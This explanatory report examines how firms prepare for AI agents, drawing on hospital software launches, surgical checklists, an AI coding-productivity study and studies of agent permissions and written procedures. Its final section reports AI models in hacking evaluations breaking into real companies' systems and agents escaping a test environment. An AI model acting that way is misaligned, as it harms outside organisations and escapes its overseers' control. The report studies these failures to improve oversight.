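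Existing data on AI incidents can't show whether bringing in lawyers early prevents harm. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 publicly reported incidents from 2020 to 2026. Only 0.4% of them, about two, contained evidence that the organisation had carried out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before certain risky uses of personal data. The other organisations didn't necessarily skip a required assessment, because the GDPR applied to fewer than half of the incidents and journalists rarely report on internal paperwork. But with so few documented cases, nobody can compare organisations that assessed the risks early with those that didn't.

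Mumtaz and colleagues report that 87.5% of the 24 incidents that organisations detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. However, the automated coding treated how an incident came to light as part of the evidence of monitoring, so the method itself produced much of the gap. The database probably also misses many incidents that firms find and fix quietly.

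No survey of in-house lawyers seems to have compared the harm from projects they joined early with the harm from projects they joined late. Even a good survey could mislead, because firms probably bring in lawyers sooner when a project looks dangerous. Projects that lawyers joined early might then have more incidents, even if the lawyers prevented some.

The AI Act will soon allow a better comparison. From December 2027, a city council that starts using a high-risk system to sort job applicants will first have to assess its effect on fundamental rights and notify the authorities of the result. Most private employers using the same system won't have to, though their other duties as deployers will be much the same. Researchers could compare how often each group limits what the system may do before launching it, and how many rejected applicants later win a complaint. Councils and companies differ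 in many ways, so comparable data from before the rule began would help.

That would test timing. To test authority, a company with hundreds of small agent projects could randomly assign half of its divisions to send lawyers' objections to the project's own manager, and the other half to send them to someone outside the project who can stop the launch. To test independence, it could plant a legal fault in a project file, give the file to lawyers who work for the project team and to lawyers with no connection to it, and count how many in each group report the fault. In each test, the company should also record which projects lawyers stopped or reduced and what those projects would have earned.

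## What do studies of earlier technologies show?

Change management is the planned work of preparing people and routines for a new technology, such as briefing directors, training overseers and consulting a lawyer before launch. Researchers have studied it for decades in factories, offices and hospitals, and they often report that technologies succeed where leaders support them and staff get training. This seems encouraging for anyone preparing to use an AI agent.

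But most of these studies measure a technology's success by whether people use it, like it or finish installing it on schedule. Far fewer measure the harm it does. By those measures of success, the oven-maker's purchasing agent would succeed once it placed 95% of the firm's orders, whether or not the clerk still read them.

### Why leaders' support can raise risk

Support from leaders tends to make people use a technology more, and more use can cause more harm even if the technology gets no worse. Suppose the agent places 60 orders a day, 2% of them are wrong, and the clerk catches half of the wrong ones. Over ten days, 12 orders are wrong and 6 get past her. The chief executive then tells every department to buy through the agent, and it places 120 orders a day. The clerk has half as long to read each one, so she catches only a quarter of the wrong ones. Over the next ten days, 24 orders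 are wrong and 18 get past her, three times as many as before, though the agent is used only twice as much.

A leader's support for a system can also remove the manual fallback. If the chief executive has promised that every order will go through the agent, the clerk may no longer be allowed to phone a supplier when a part is urgent. A less enthusiastic leader might still have allowed those calls.

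"Management support" can mean pressing staff to use a system or paying for what makes it safe, such as a second clerk. A survey that asks staff whether management backs the project can't easily separate the two. A few hospital studies are more useful because they counted deaths.

### More deaths after a launch in Pittsburgh

Computerised physician order entry lets doctors order drugs and tests on a computer instead of paper, which eliminates illegible handwriting and allows the software to check doses. It usually seems to help. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a meta-analysis, found about half as many preventable injuries from drugs with computer ordering as with paper. Only six studies measured such injuries, and the analysis left out children.

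In October 2002, the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched to a commercial ordering system across the whole hospital in six days. It wanted to be one of the first American children's hospitals to put every order through the computer, according to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006).

Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, tested whether the system had saved lives. They examined 1,942 children transferred to Pittsburgh from other hospitals for specialist care. In the 13 months before the launch, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%), compared with 36 of 548 (6.57%) in the five months after it. After the researchers adjusted for other influences on mortality, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the launch (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

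The new routine seems to have delayed these children's care. Doctors had been able to write orders while a child was still on the way, but now they could not enter an order in the computer until the hospital had registered the patient. Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, described other delays in an interview, *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). A handwritten order took seconds, but an order on the computer for a child entering intensive care might take 10 to 20 clicks. Nurses used to get urgent drugs from a machine near the bed, but now the order had to go through the computer first. While the pharmacist was processing it, the doctor could not add another, even if the child had got worse.

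Some of these steps were safeguards. A pharmacist who checks each order catches some wrong doses, and for most patients a short wait does no harm. For a child who needed a drug within minutes, the wait was probably more dangerous than the error it prevented. Carcillo doubted that the hospital would let anyone bypass the system, because administrators would then ask why they had bought it.

*The introduction of computerized physician order entry and change management* (Upperman, Staley and Friend, 2005) described the same system's introduction as successful, in the same journal, a month before Han and colleagues published their results. The Hospitalist notes that research by Upperman had found a significant reduction in harm from drugs. Both accounts could be right if the system prevented many small injuries across the hospital but delayed treatment for a few very sick children.

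### How Seattle prepared

Seattle Children's Hospital launched the same vendor's system about a year after Pittsburgh. Before the launch, leaders from the two hospitals worked out together what had gone wrong in Pittsburgh, and Seattle changed its plans accordingly.

| | Pittsburgh, 2002 | Seattle, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made sets of orders | None that worked properly | Standard sets, to reduce the time spent entering orders |
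| Drugs in an emergency | Only through the computer | Staff could still get them outside the system |
| Doctors and nurses | The new routine took them away from the bedside | Leaders stressed talking face to face |
| Deaths among transferred children | 2.80% before, 6.57% after | 9.6% before, 6.29% after (intensive care only) |

*Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared deaths in Seattle's paediatric intensive care unit in the 13 months before and after the order entry system was launched. Mortality fell from 4.22% to 3.46%. Neither this fall nor the one among transferred children was statistically significant, so the study shows no sign of harm but doesn't establish a benefit. Del Beccaro and colleagues considered the lessons from Pittsburgh essential to their success.

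A comparison of two hospitals can't prove that preparation saved Seattle's patients, because the hospitals also differed in staff, patients, buildings and much else, and any of those differences could account for the results. Seattle's study counted only children in intensive care, so even before the launch its transferred children died more than three times as often as those in Pittsburgh's. It also included only 284 transferred children, about 20 of whom died, so a few more or fewer deaths would have changed the rates a good deal.

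The Pittsburgh result rests on only five months, which ran through the winter, when more children may be seriously ill. Han and colleagues still found a rise when they compared those months with the same months a year earlier, so the season is a less likely explanation. But in a letter about the study, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) pointed out that the hospital had changed its procedures along with its software. This makes it hard to tell whether the software itself caused the rise, though a firm that buys an AI agent will usually change its procedures too.

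In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), seven specialists reviewed both studies and called their results "almost non-comparable" rather than contradictory. They also thought the outcome of such projects often depends more on the organisation than on the particular technology.

Evidence from other hospitals fits that opinion. OHSU's *CPOE Bibliography* (2019) describes a comparison of two Dutch hospitals that used the same ordering system on the same computer. The system failed in the university hospital that housed the computer and succeeded in the regional one. The technology can't explain that difference. However, the researchers judged whether the hospitals managed to introduce the system, not how many patients were harmed.

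A third American children's hospital, at Stanford, started using the Pittsburgh vendor's system in November 2007. During the project its board tracked 32 indicators, including deaths. The hospital's chief medical information officer, Christopher Longhurst, says in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that deaths were included because of what had happened in Pittsburgh. In the 18 months after the launch, the adjusted death rate fell by 20%. Stanford Medicine (2010) quotes Longhurst as saying that no hospital had previously shown such a fall after introducing computer ordering.

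The 95% confidence interval in Longhurst's paper runs from 0.8% to 40%, so the true effect could be close to zero. A hospital whose board watches deaths that closely may also have been improving in other ways. Still, this board supported the technology and asked whether it was causing deaths. A survey question about "management support" would not have distinguished it from a board that only wanted every order entered by computer.

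*Creating a Healthcare Culture of Patient Safety* (Dean, 2007) looked back at how ready hospital staff in Pittsburgh had been for the change. Readiness is hard to establish afterwards, because people who have lived through a bad launch may well remember being less ready than they felt at the time.

The Pittsburgh result was also unusual. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* draws on a review of 20 studies of electronic prescribing for children. Most of the studies that measured errors found a significant reduction, but three of the 20 suggested possible harm. Together, these studies suggest that computer ordering is usually an improvement. They provide weaker evidence that a careless launch can make it dangerous for a minority of patients.

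### The same checklist in volunteer hospitals and in a whole province

An ordering system is complicated, and each hospital adapts it. A surgical safety checklist is much simpler. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which staff are supposed to go through aloud at three points in an operation. They confirm, for example, who the patient is and which side of the body the surgeon will cut.

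Haynes and colleagues tried a safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries and published the results in 2009. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, according to *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams*, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* points out that this happened even though teams did not complete every item, and that people have debated whether the checklist itself or the accompanying change in culture saved lives.

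Ontario then made its hospitals adopt checklists. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 215,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital started using a checklist. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82% and the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%. Neither change was statistically significant.

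If the small fall in deaths in Ontario was real, the checklist may have saved about 60 lives per 100,000 operations. But the fall was much smaller than in the first trial, in which deaths fell by nearly half.

One explanation is that many teams in Ontario did not really use the checklist. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, and found that teams reviewed the checklist inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it wasn't. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports similar doubts from Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard. This would be a form of symbolic compliance, and it would inflate the adoption figures.

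The results may also differ because Ontario's hospitals had fewer complications to begin with, leaving less for a checklist to prevent, although the two studies may have counted complications differently. Three months may be too short for teams to change how they talk to each other. Or the first trial may have overestimated the benefit, since it compared each hospital only with its own past, and the hospitals knew they were taking part.

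Orders from above can work. In 2009, the managers of a large hospital in Chile made the checklist a standard of care, and *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* reports that the odds of death fell by almost 30%. Perhaps the managers of one hospital can see whether surgeons are using a checklist, whereas provincial officials mostly see the forms.

South Carolina tried a voluntary programme instead. *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes its twelve parts, in which each hospital formed a team of clinical and executive leaders. According to results published in 2017, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the 14 hospitals that completed the programme and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% in the others. This is better evidence than a comparison of one hospital with its past. But the hospitals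 chose whether to join and finish, and those that finished probably cared more about safety from the start.

Designs like these are typical of the field. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviewed 13 studies, all of which used convenience samples, meaning whichever patients were easiest to study.

The clerk's approval screen is also a checklist. If it marks 100% of the agent's orders as reviewed, her manager knows only that she clicked the button for each one. He would learn more about how she reviews them by sitting beside her for an hour.

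### Sixteen heart surgery teams

Amy Edmondson, Richard Bohmer and Gary Pisano studied 16 hospitals that were adopting a new method of heart surgery (*Disrupted Routines*, 2001). In conventional surgery, the surgeon cuts through the breastbone and can see and clamp the aorta. In the new method, the surgeon worked through a small opening between the ribs and blocked the aorta with a balloon threaded up from the groin. The surgeon could not see whether the balloon was in the right place, so an anaesthetist had to watch it on an ultrasound screen and say if it moved. Other team members had to speak up about pressures that the surgeon would once have judged alone.

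All the hospitals had excellent heart surgery departments, and all the teams took the same short course from the manufacturer. Some teams went on to use the method regularly, while others hardly used it. Factors such as the hospital's resources, the surgeon's seniority and support from top management did not explain the difference. One of the slower teams had an experienced chief surgeon who had used the method about 60 times elsewhere and had the backing of his administrators. A young surgeon's team at a community hospital learned faster.

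The successful teams had prepared differently. Their leaders chose the members carefully, explained why the operation needed each of them, and held a full rehearsal before the first patient. During the first operations the leaders encouraged members to say what they noticed, and afterwards the team discussed what to change. This depended on what Edmondson and her colleagues call psychological safety, the belief that a person can speak up without being punished.

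This is the study people most often want to apply to AI, and the comparison is good in some respects. Just as the surgeon couldn't see the balloon, the clerk can't see why the agent dropped a supplier, so she depends on the warehouse and finance department to tell her when something looks odd. The oven-maker could copy the rehearsal cheaply by running the agent for a week on last year's stock file, with no real money, and then asking everyone what surprised them.

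But this study also measured use. Its index of success included the number of new operations a hospital performed and their share of its heart surgery. A team that tried the method and returned to the old one counted as less successful, although returning may have been safer for its patients. A companion paper by the same researchers followed 660 patients and measured how quickly the teams got faster at the operation. Neither paper shows that the teams that learned well had fewer deaths. Sixteen teams are also too few to show that support from management is useless.

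### When support and training matter

Management has a bigger role in the findings of larger collections of studies. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Rajeev Sharma and Philip Yetton combined the results of earlier research on information systems. Studies of management support had reached very different conclusions, which Sharma and Yetton attributed to task interdependence, the degree to which people need one another's work to do their own.

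Sharma and Yetton found that the association between management support and a new system's success was much stronger where tasks were interdependent. A person can learn a new spreadsheet without management's support, but a shared ordering system is useless to the warehouse if the sales team won't enter its orders, and only management can change the sales team's duties or bonuses.

Their 2007 meta-analysis did the same for training, and found that the effect of training depended on the system's technical complexity as well as on task interdependence. The average benefit of training would therefore mislead a manager whose system is much simpler or more complex than most. It might also mislead a manager whose training course teaches staff only which buttons to press, when they mainly need to learn how their work affects the next department.

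Heart surgery is highly interdependent work, so on this theory management support should have mattered a great deal to the 16 teams. Possibly every hospital had given enough support for the project to start, and more made no difference. Or the manager whose support mattered may have been the surgeon who led the team. The oven-maker's agent deals with the stock file, the suppliers, the warehouse and the bank, so its work is interdependent too. Both studies would therefore support having the operations director get the departments involved to agree on a routine, whether or not the chief executive makes a speech.

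These meta-analyses have the same weakness as the studies they combine. In much of this research, one person rates both the cause and the result. A project manager might score both management's support and the project's success from one to seven on the same afternoon. If the project went well, she may remember everyone as supportive.

The bias alone can produce a correlation. For example, if support has no effect on success, but the respondent's mood accounts for a third of the variation in each answer, the two answers will have a correlation of about 0.33. Many researchers would publish a correlation of that size. Surveying more people will not remove the bias, because their answers will be biased in the same way.

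In 2009, Sharma, Yetton and Crawford reviewed studies of whether people use software more when they think it is useful. The correlation was much stronger in studies where people rated their own use on a vague scale than in those where the computer recorded it, so some of the apparent effect came from the questionnaire.

Most surveys of executives about AI have the same weakness, as do studies of safety climate that ask workers about both their managers and their injuries. Han and colleagues avoided it by using hospital records of deaths, which don't depend on what anyone thinks of the software. A firm can avoid it too, by asking staff about leaders' support and taking the figures for losses from its accounts.

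### Do 70% of change projects fail?

Consultants often say that 70% of change projects fail. In *Do 70 Per Cent of All Organizational Change Initiatives Really Fail?* (2011), Mark Hughes examined five publications that stated this figure and found no valid and reliable evidence for it in any of them.

An early version of the claim that 70% of change efforts fail appeared in 1993, in a bestselling book by Michael Hammer and James Champy about re-engineering, the then-fashionable practice of redesigning a company's processes from scratch. Their "unscientific estimate" was that 50% to 70% of re-engineering efforts did not achieve the dramatic results the companies intended. Later writers dropped the 50% and the word "unscientific", and applied the number to every kind of change. Hammer later complained that people had distorted the remark, and wrote that re-engineering had no inherent failure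 rate.

Hughes doubted that a single failure rate for change projects could mean much, though he did not show that most projects succeed. Projects differ widely, and people disagree about what counts as failure. Pittsburgh's ordering system, for example, was reported as a success in one paper and as a possible cause of deaths in another. A company may also do well without making "dramatic" savings, or meet its target but no longer check its work.

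The 70% figure matters because it makes preparation look like a way to avoid having a project cancelled. A leader who fears being among the 70% will probably push harder for people to use the new system, but the leader of an unsafe project should let it fail.

### A target to double output with AI

The best recent evidence about AI comes from a mid-sized software firm whose leaders strongly supported using it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer emailed the firm's engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The firm set no limit on their spending on AI coding tools. It measured productivity by pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review before they become part of the product.

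*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output after starting with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

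The firm met its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Very little of this increase happened when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began to use AI, and kept growing as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, and that the rest of the increase reflected company-wide changes. They can't be sure of the exact size of AI's effect because nobody assigned the tools at random.

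They also checked whether developers were gaming the target. Pull requests got larger, so developers weren't just splitting up their work, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Much of the extra work went into new features and bug fixes, and by the usual standard of change management the effort was a great success.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

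The number of pull requests that got no human review grew faster than their share. For every 100 pull requests that the firm handled at the start, it handled about 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so reviewers weren't neglecting their work. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and dealt with the extra work by approving more without comment.

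It isn't clear that this did any harm. Developers did not later have to reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. People who worry about excess caution could reasonably say that much of the human review had been a waste of time, or that the AI reviewers were doing it just as well.

He and his colleagues are more careful. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, and note that their measures would miss security flaws, outages and code that gets harder to maintain. A reviewer who reads less also finds less to reverse. The company's leaders were watching merged pull requests, a figure that would look the same whether reviewers had become less careful or had learned which code needs reading.

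One company's results also can't show what mandates usually do. This company was keen on AI, and much of its code was new. In its older code, output rose by a statistically insignificant 12%. He and his colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on the gains rather than an average. They advise firms that set output targets to also set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. This company gave its output target a date, a number and a senior sponsor, but did none of this for review.

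### What carries over to AI agents

A surgical checklist does nothing unless somebody reads it out, so it stops helping when staff lose interest. An AI purchasing agent, however, will go on placing orders if the clerk stops opening its messages, and the adoption figures will look better than ever. Neglect therefore leaves an agent unsupervised, whereas older research treats neglect of a new technology as a failure to get its benefits.

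In Pittsburgh, the computer slowed down people who needed to act quickly, and Seattle responded by keeping a way to get drugs without it. The oven-maker needs a similar backup, such as a list of phone numbers and an account for buying urgent parts by hand. None of the hospitals had to plan for a system that might order a drug by itself, but the oven-maker's agent can act too soon as well as too late, so the company also needs a quick way to stop it.

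Updates are a bigger problem for anyone relying on the older studies. According to Longhurst, nearly all of the rise in deaths in Pittsburgh came in the first three months, and the hospital then reversed it. Staff could learn the system's faults because most stayed the same until somebody fixed them. Edmondson's surgical teams improved with practice on a device that was the same every week. But an agent's vendor may change the underlying model several times a year, and what the clerk has learned about the old model's mistakes may be wrong for the new one.

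The software firm had three major model releases in the last eight months of the study, and He and colleagues could not separate their effects. When they tested a made-up release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. So a company with over two years of detailed records couldn't tell from its output what each new model had changed, and the oven-maker couldn't do so from its monthly totals. The oven-maker could instead keep a file of fifty awkward orders, including the one for 4,000 fans, and run them through each new version before the clerk has to work with that version.

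Change-management plans usually have a launch date, after which the project team moves on. With an agent, a firm would have to repeat the rehearsal and the discussion afterwards at each major update. That makes them a running cost, which a finance director who approved a one-off training budget may not have expected.

Other findings probably carry over with less adjustment. Work that crosses departments will still need managers to settle who does what. Busy people will still tick boxes without doing the checks, and the clerk has more boxes to tick than a surgical team. Leaders will still get more of whatever they measure, so the oven-maker's directors could copy Stanford's board and put the savings on the same page as the money lost to wrong orders and the time it took to stop the agent in the last drill.

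Seattle could prepare well partly because Pittsburgh's leaders were willing to discuss what had gone wrong and its doctors published data on the deaths. That openness also led Stanford's board to watch for a rise in mortality. Firms that use AI agents have less to learn from, since few have published comparable counts of harm before and after a launch, and firms have little reason to tell competitors what went wrong.

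## Can limits built into software replace prepared people?

If a vendor changes the model behind the purchasing agent four times a year, the oven-maker has to repeat its rehearsals and training each time. Making harmful actions impossible would be cheaper. An agent without permission to change bank details can't change them, even when the clerk is tired, and a spending cap still works just as well on the sixtieth order.

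Limits like these are probably enough to prevent some kinds of harm, even in a firm with poorly informed directors and an untrained clerk. But people have to choose each limit, set it up correctly and leave it in place, and a firm can get any of these steps wrong.

### Six limits and the choices behind them

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose that a deployer sort an agent's possible actions into three tiers before launch: those it may take alone, those it may only propose until a person approves them, and those it may never take, whatever its instructions. In their example, an agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge may compare medicine lists on its own and draft instructions for a clinician to approve, but may never sign the discharge order. They developed the scheme with two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested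 it on a working system.

Narrow permissions are the simplest way to enforce such tiers. The oven-maker's IT department could give the agent its own login, which can read the stock file and place orders but not open the bank details. Somebody who knows purchasing has to decide what the agent needs. Permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and Arora and colleagues want deployers to forbid such combinations too. Adding a supplier and paying one are both routine, but an agent that can do both could pay a fraudster who has sent it a convincing email.

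A spending cap limits what a mistake can cost. The finance director has to choose the amount and whether it applies to each order, the day's total or both.

A firm can make some actions reversible by planning ahead. It could hold every order for two hours before sending it, or let the agent buy only from suppliers who accept returns. The delay helps only if someone checks the orders before they go out, so the firm has to decide who will.

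Automatic checks can compare each order with past purchases and hold any that look odd, such as the one for 4,000 fans. These checks can outperform people, as Anthropic's classifier did at blocking dangerous commands. The firm still has to decide what counts as odd and who deals with the held orders. If the check holds fifty harmless orders a day, approval fatigue will probably return.

An isolated test environment is a copy of the firm's systems where the agent's mistakes affect nothing outside the copy. Someone has to decide which connections to cut and then check that they are cut.

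Finally, the firm can release the agent in stages, starting with standard screws. It then has to decide what record would justify moving on to steel. Arora and colleagues want teams to set a measurable threshold beforehand, because otherwise nobody can show that using the agent was a mistake. In their hospital case, delays and medication errors would have to fall by at least 20% over 90 patients.

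A short stage can miss a rare fault. If one order in 1,000 contains a very expensive mistake, a trial of 100 orders has about a 90% chance of containing none, and a trial of 3,000 has about a 5% chance. The oven-maker may not be able to rely on the vendor's tests instead. Arora and colleagues cite an index of 30 deployed agents, 25 of which had no published internal safety evaluation, though some of their developers may have run unpublished tests.

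### The purchasing agent in numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on these choices. The agent places 1,000 orders a week, and ten are faulty. Nine of the faults cost €200 each and one costs €20,000, so the firm loses €21,800 a week if nobody catches any of them.

| What the firm does | Staff time | Expected loss from faults | Weekly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews nothing | €0 | €21,800 | €21,800 |
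| Has the clerk review every order | €2,000 | €18,748 | €20,748 |
| Caps the agent so that the 20 largest orders go to careful review | €200 | €5,800 | €6,000 |
| Sets the cap at €25,000, above every order | €0 | €21,800 | €21,800 |

Reviewing every order catches 14% of faults, about the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment. That saves €3,052 and costs €2,000 in staff time, so the firm is €1,052 better off. Under the lower cap, a reviewer catches the large fault four times in five. The expected loss is €4,000 from the large fault and €1,800 from the small ones, which nobody looks for.

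The lower cap cuts the weekly cost by more than 70% and takes a tenth of the staff time of full review, but most of that benefit depends on the reviewer being good at the job. The cap only determines which orders a person reads, and that person still has to recognise the bad ones. If the person reading those twenty orders also caught only 14% of faults, the weekly cost would be €19,200.

The cap probably helps the reviewer do her job well, because the firm now pays for €10 of her time on each order instead of €2. Both the software and the reviewer deserve some of the credit.

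The €25,000 cap is the same software with a different number in it. Perhaps the operations director raised it after a steel delivery came late. An auditor who asked only whether the agent had a spending cap would get the same answer with either cap.

The calculation also assumes that the expensive fault is in a large order. But the agent might buy €90 worth of the wrong gasket and stop the production line for two days. If that caused the €20,000 loss, the lower cap would let the order through, and the firm would spend €22,000 a week, slightly more than if it had reviewed nothing. Someone who knows the factory has to tell the project team which cheap parts can stop the line.

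The firm could also take the twenty largest orders away from the agent. Tomašev and colleagues point out that closely monitoring high-consequence tasks can cost more than having a person do the work. In this example, reviewing the large orders and missing one large fault in five costs €4,200 a week. If the clerk could place the same orders by hand for €800, that would be cheaper as long as her own mistakes cost less than €3,400.

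### When waiting costs more than it saves

The calculation so far includes only the agent's costs. Suppose the agent also saves the firm €8,000 a week through lower prices, less staff time and fewer of the mistakes people used to make. Compared with having no agent, the firm would still be €13,800 a week worse off under the €25,000 cap, but €2,000 a week better off under the lower cap.

If the IT department needs three weeks to set up the lower cap, waiting avoids an expected loss of €41,400. But if the cap already works and the lawyer wants another thirteen weeks for a general review, waiting costs €26,000. The review may still be worth it if it is likely to uncover an expensive problem.

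If an agent is already worth more each week than its faults and reviews cost under the existing limits, a firm loses money by delaying its launch, unless the delay is the only way to get an improvement that will recover the loss. The oven-maker can train its reviewer while the agent is running, so it shouldn't postpone the launch for training. It may have to rebuild the agent's connections to other systems before launch. If that took ten weeks and halved the weekly cost of €6,000, the firm would give up €20,000 during the delay and recover it about seven weeks after launch.

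The answer would change if the agent saved more, say €30,000 a week. The firm would then be better off running it even with the useless cap, and people who worry about excess caution would be right to object to a long delay. The firm should still lower the cap as soon as possible, because doing so is worth €15,800 a week.

This method is much less reliable for rare disasters. Suppose a fraudster has a 1 in 400 chance each week of getting the agent to redirect a €2 million payment. That adds €5,000 to the expected weekly cost and turns the gain of €2,000 into a loss of €3,000. Yet the firm would have about an 88% chance of avoiding such a fraud in the first year. The operations director would then have a year of savings to show the board, and anyone who had argued for waiting would look foolish.

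Arora and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which irreversible or high-stakes actions disqualify an agent, however useful it is. That may be too strict for a large steel order, but it makes sense for changing bank details. The agent never needs to do this, so the firm can remove the permission without losing any of the €8,000.

### Written procedures for an agent

A firm can also put its purchasing policy into the agent's instructions. This is easy, but less reliable than withholding permissions, because an agent can fail to follow instructions.

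Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested whether written procedures improve an agent's work. They put an operating procedure of about 5,200 characters before each task and compared the results with the same model's results without it. The tasks came from a benchmark that simulates administrative work in American healthcare, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. An agent passed a task only if the records it left met every required check.

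On requests for advance approval, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 10 of 25 tasks with the procedure and 6 without it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7-code each improved from 3 to 8, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7 either way. But Gemini did clearly worse with the procedure on tasks where the agent had to assess requests for the insurer.

Weaker models mostly gained nothing from the full procedure, and some did worse. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.6, passed 2 of 20 tasks without help and 1 with the procedure. It passed 4 when the only addition was a sentence telling it to re-read every record it had changed and confirm the change had been saved. Johnson and Naimi suggest that a long procedure competes with the task when a model has little capacity to spare. They acknowledge that differences this small could easily be due to chance.

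The wording of the instructions also mattered. The procedure told agents to "drive the case to its correct terminal status", and one model kept following a tool's recommendation to submit requests it should have held back, even when given permission to override the tool. When Johnson and Naimi rewrote the paragraph so that refusing, asking for more information and escalating all counted as finishing the job, the model no longer made the most persistent of these errors. An instruction to "fill every stock request" could similarly lead the purchasing agent to order 4,000 fans, even if the next line allowed it to ask questions.

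Opus 4.8 did best, passing 17 of 25 tasks on a single attempt, when it also had a description of what finished work on the particular case should contain, based on the relevant policy and published standards. Johnson and Naimi had refined these descriptions after seeing failures on the same tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Someone also has to know the work well enough to supply the standards, which is hard for an unprepared firm.

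Johnson and Naimi were testing a framework of their own. Their study measured whether agents did their work correctly, not whether they avoided causing harm, and it did not test approval by a person or rules that software enforces. The oven-maker could reasonably try a written procedure, but it should compare results with and without it on the model it uses, and again after each update. Even with the detailed descriptions, Opus 4.8 failed 8 of the 25 tasks, so an instruction not to change bank details is a poor substitute for removing the agent's permission to change them.

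### Test environments that were not isolated

AI companies test their newest models' hacking ability by giving them targets in a simulated network. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models in such tests had got into the systems of real companies. These models used internet access that was open by mistake, unlike the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which had exploited an unknown flaw to escape their test environment.

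All three companies were working with Irregular, a firm that tests the security of AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had got into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but this was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until the review in July.

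Anthropic says staff could have caught the problem or made it less likely by testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, monitoring the logs during the tests, or reading the transcripts and network records more carefully afterwards. Anthropic also thinks the models would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had explained which systems were part of the exercise.

A rule about when to give up might also have helped. In two of the three incidents, the models turned to real systems after having trouble reaching the simulated target. Arora and colleagues argue that "keep trying" is a decision about what an agent may do, and that deployers should set a maximum number of attempts.

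Anthropic had run the tests without the safeguards it adds to its public models, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Leaving them out made sense for the test, but it meant that much more depended on the isolation, which each company seems to have assumed was in place.

Meta's incident became public in early August. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, by Griffin and Metz, quotes a Meta spokesman who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said Meta had learned of the breach from Irregular. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*. OpenAI also disclosed a breach, which a source quoted by Griffin and Metz said happened during the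 same Irregular evaluation. One supplier's mistake could therefore affect several customers, as it could if the oven-maker and its competitors all bought their spending controls from one vendor.

Google's model reached three companies in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Such tests typically had internet access, and it was unclear how each side expected them to run. This is one anonymous account, but it fits Anthropic's description of a misunderstanding.

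Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and told Irregular and the affected organisations four days later. It promised more monitoring and stricter checks on vendors, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Meta promised a full retrospective. Google contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests.

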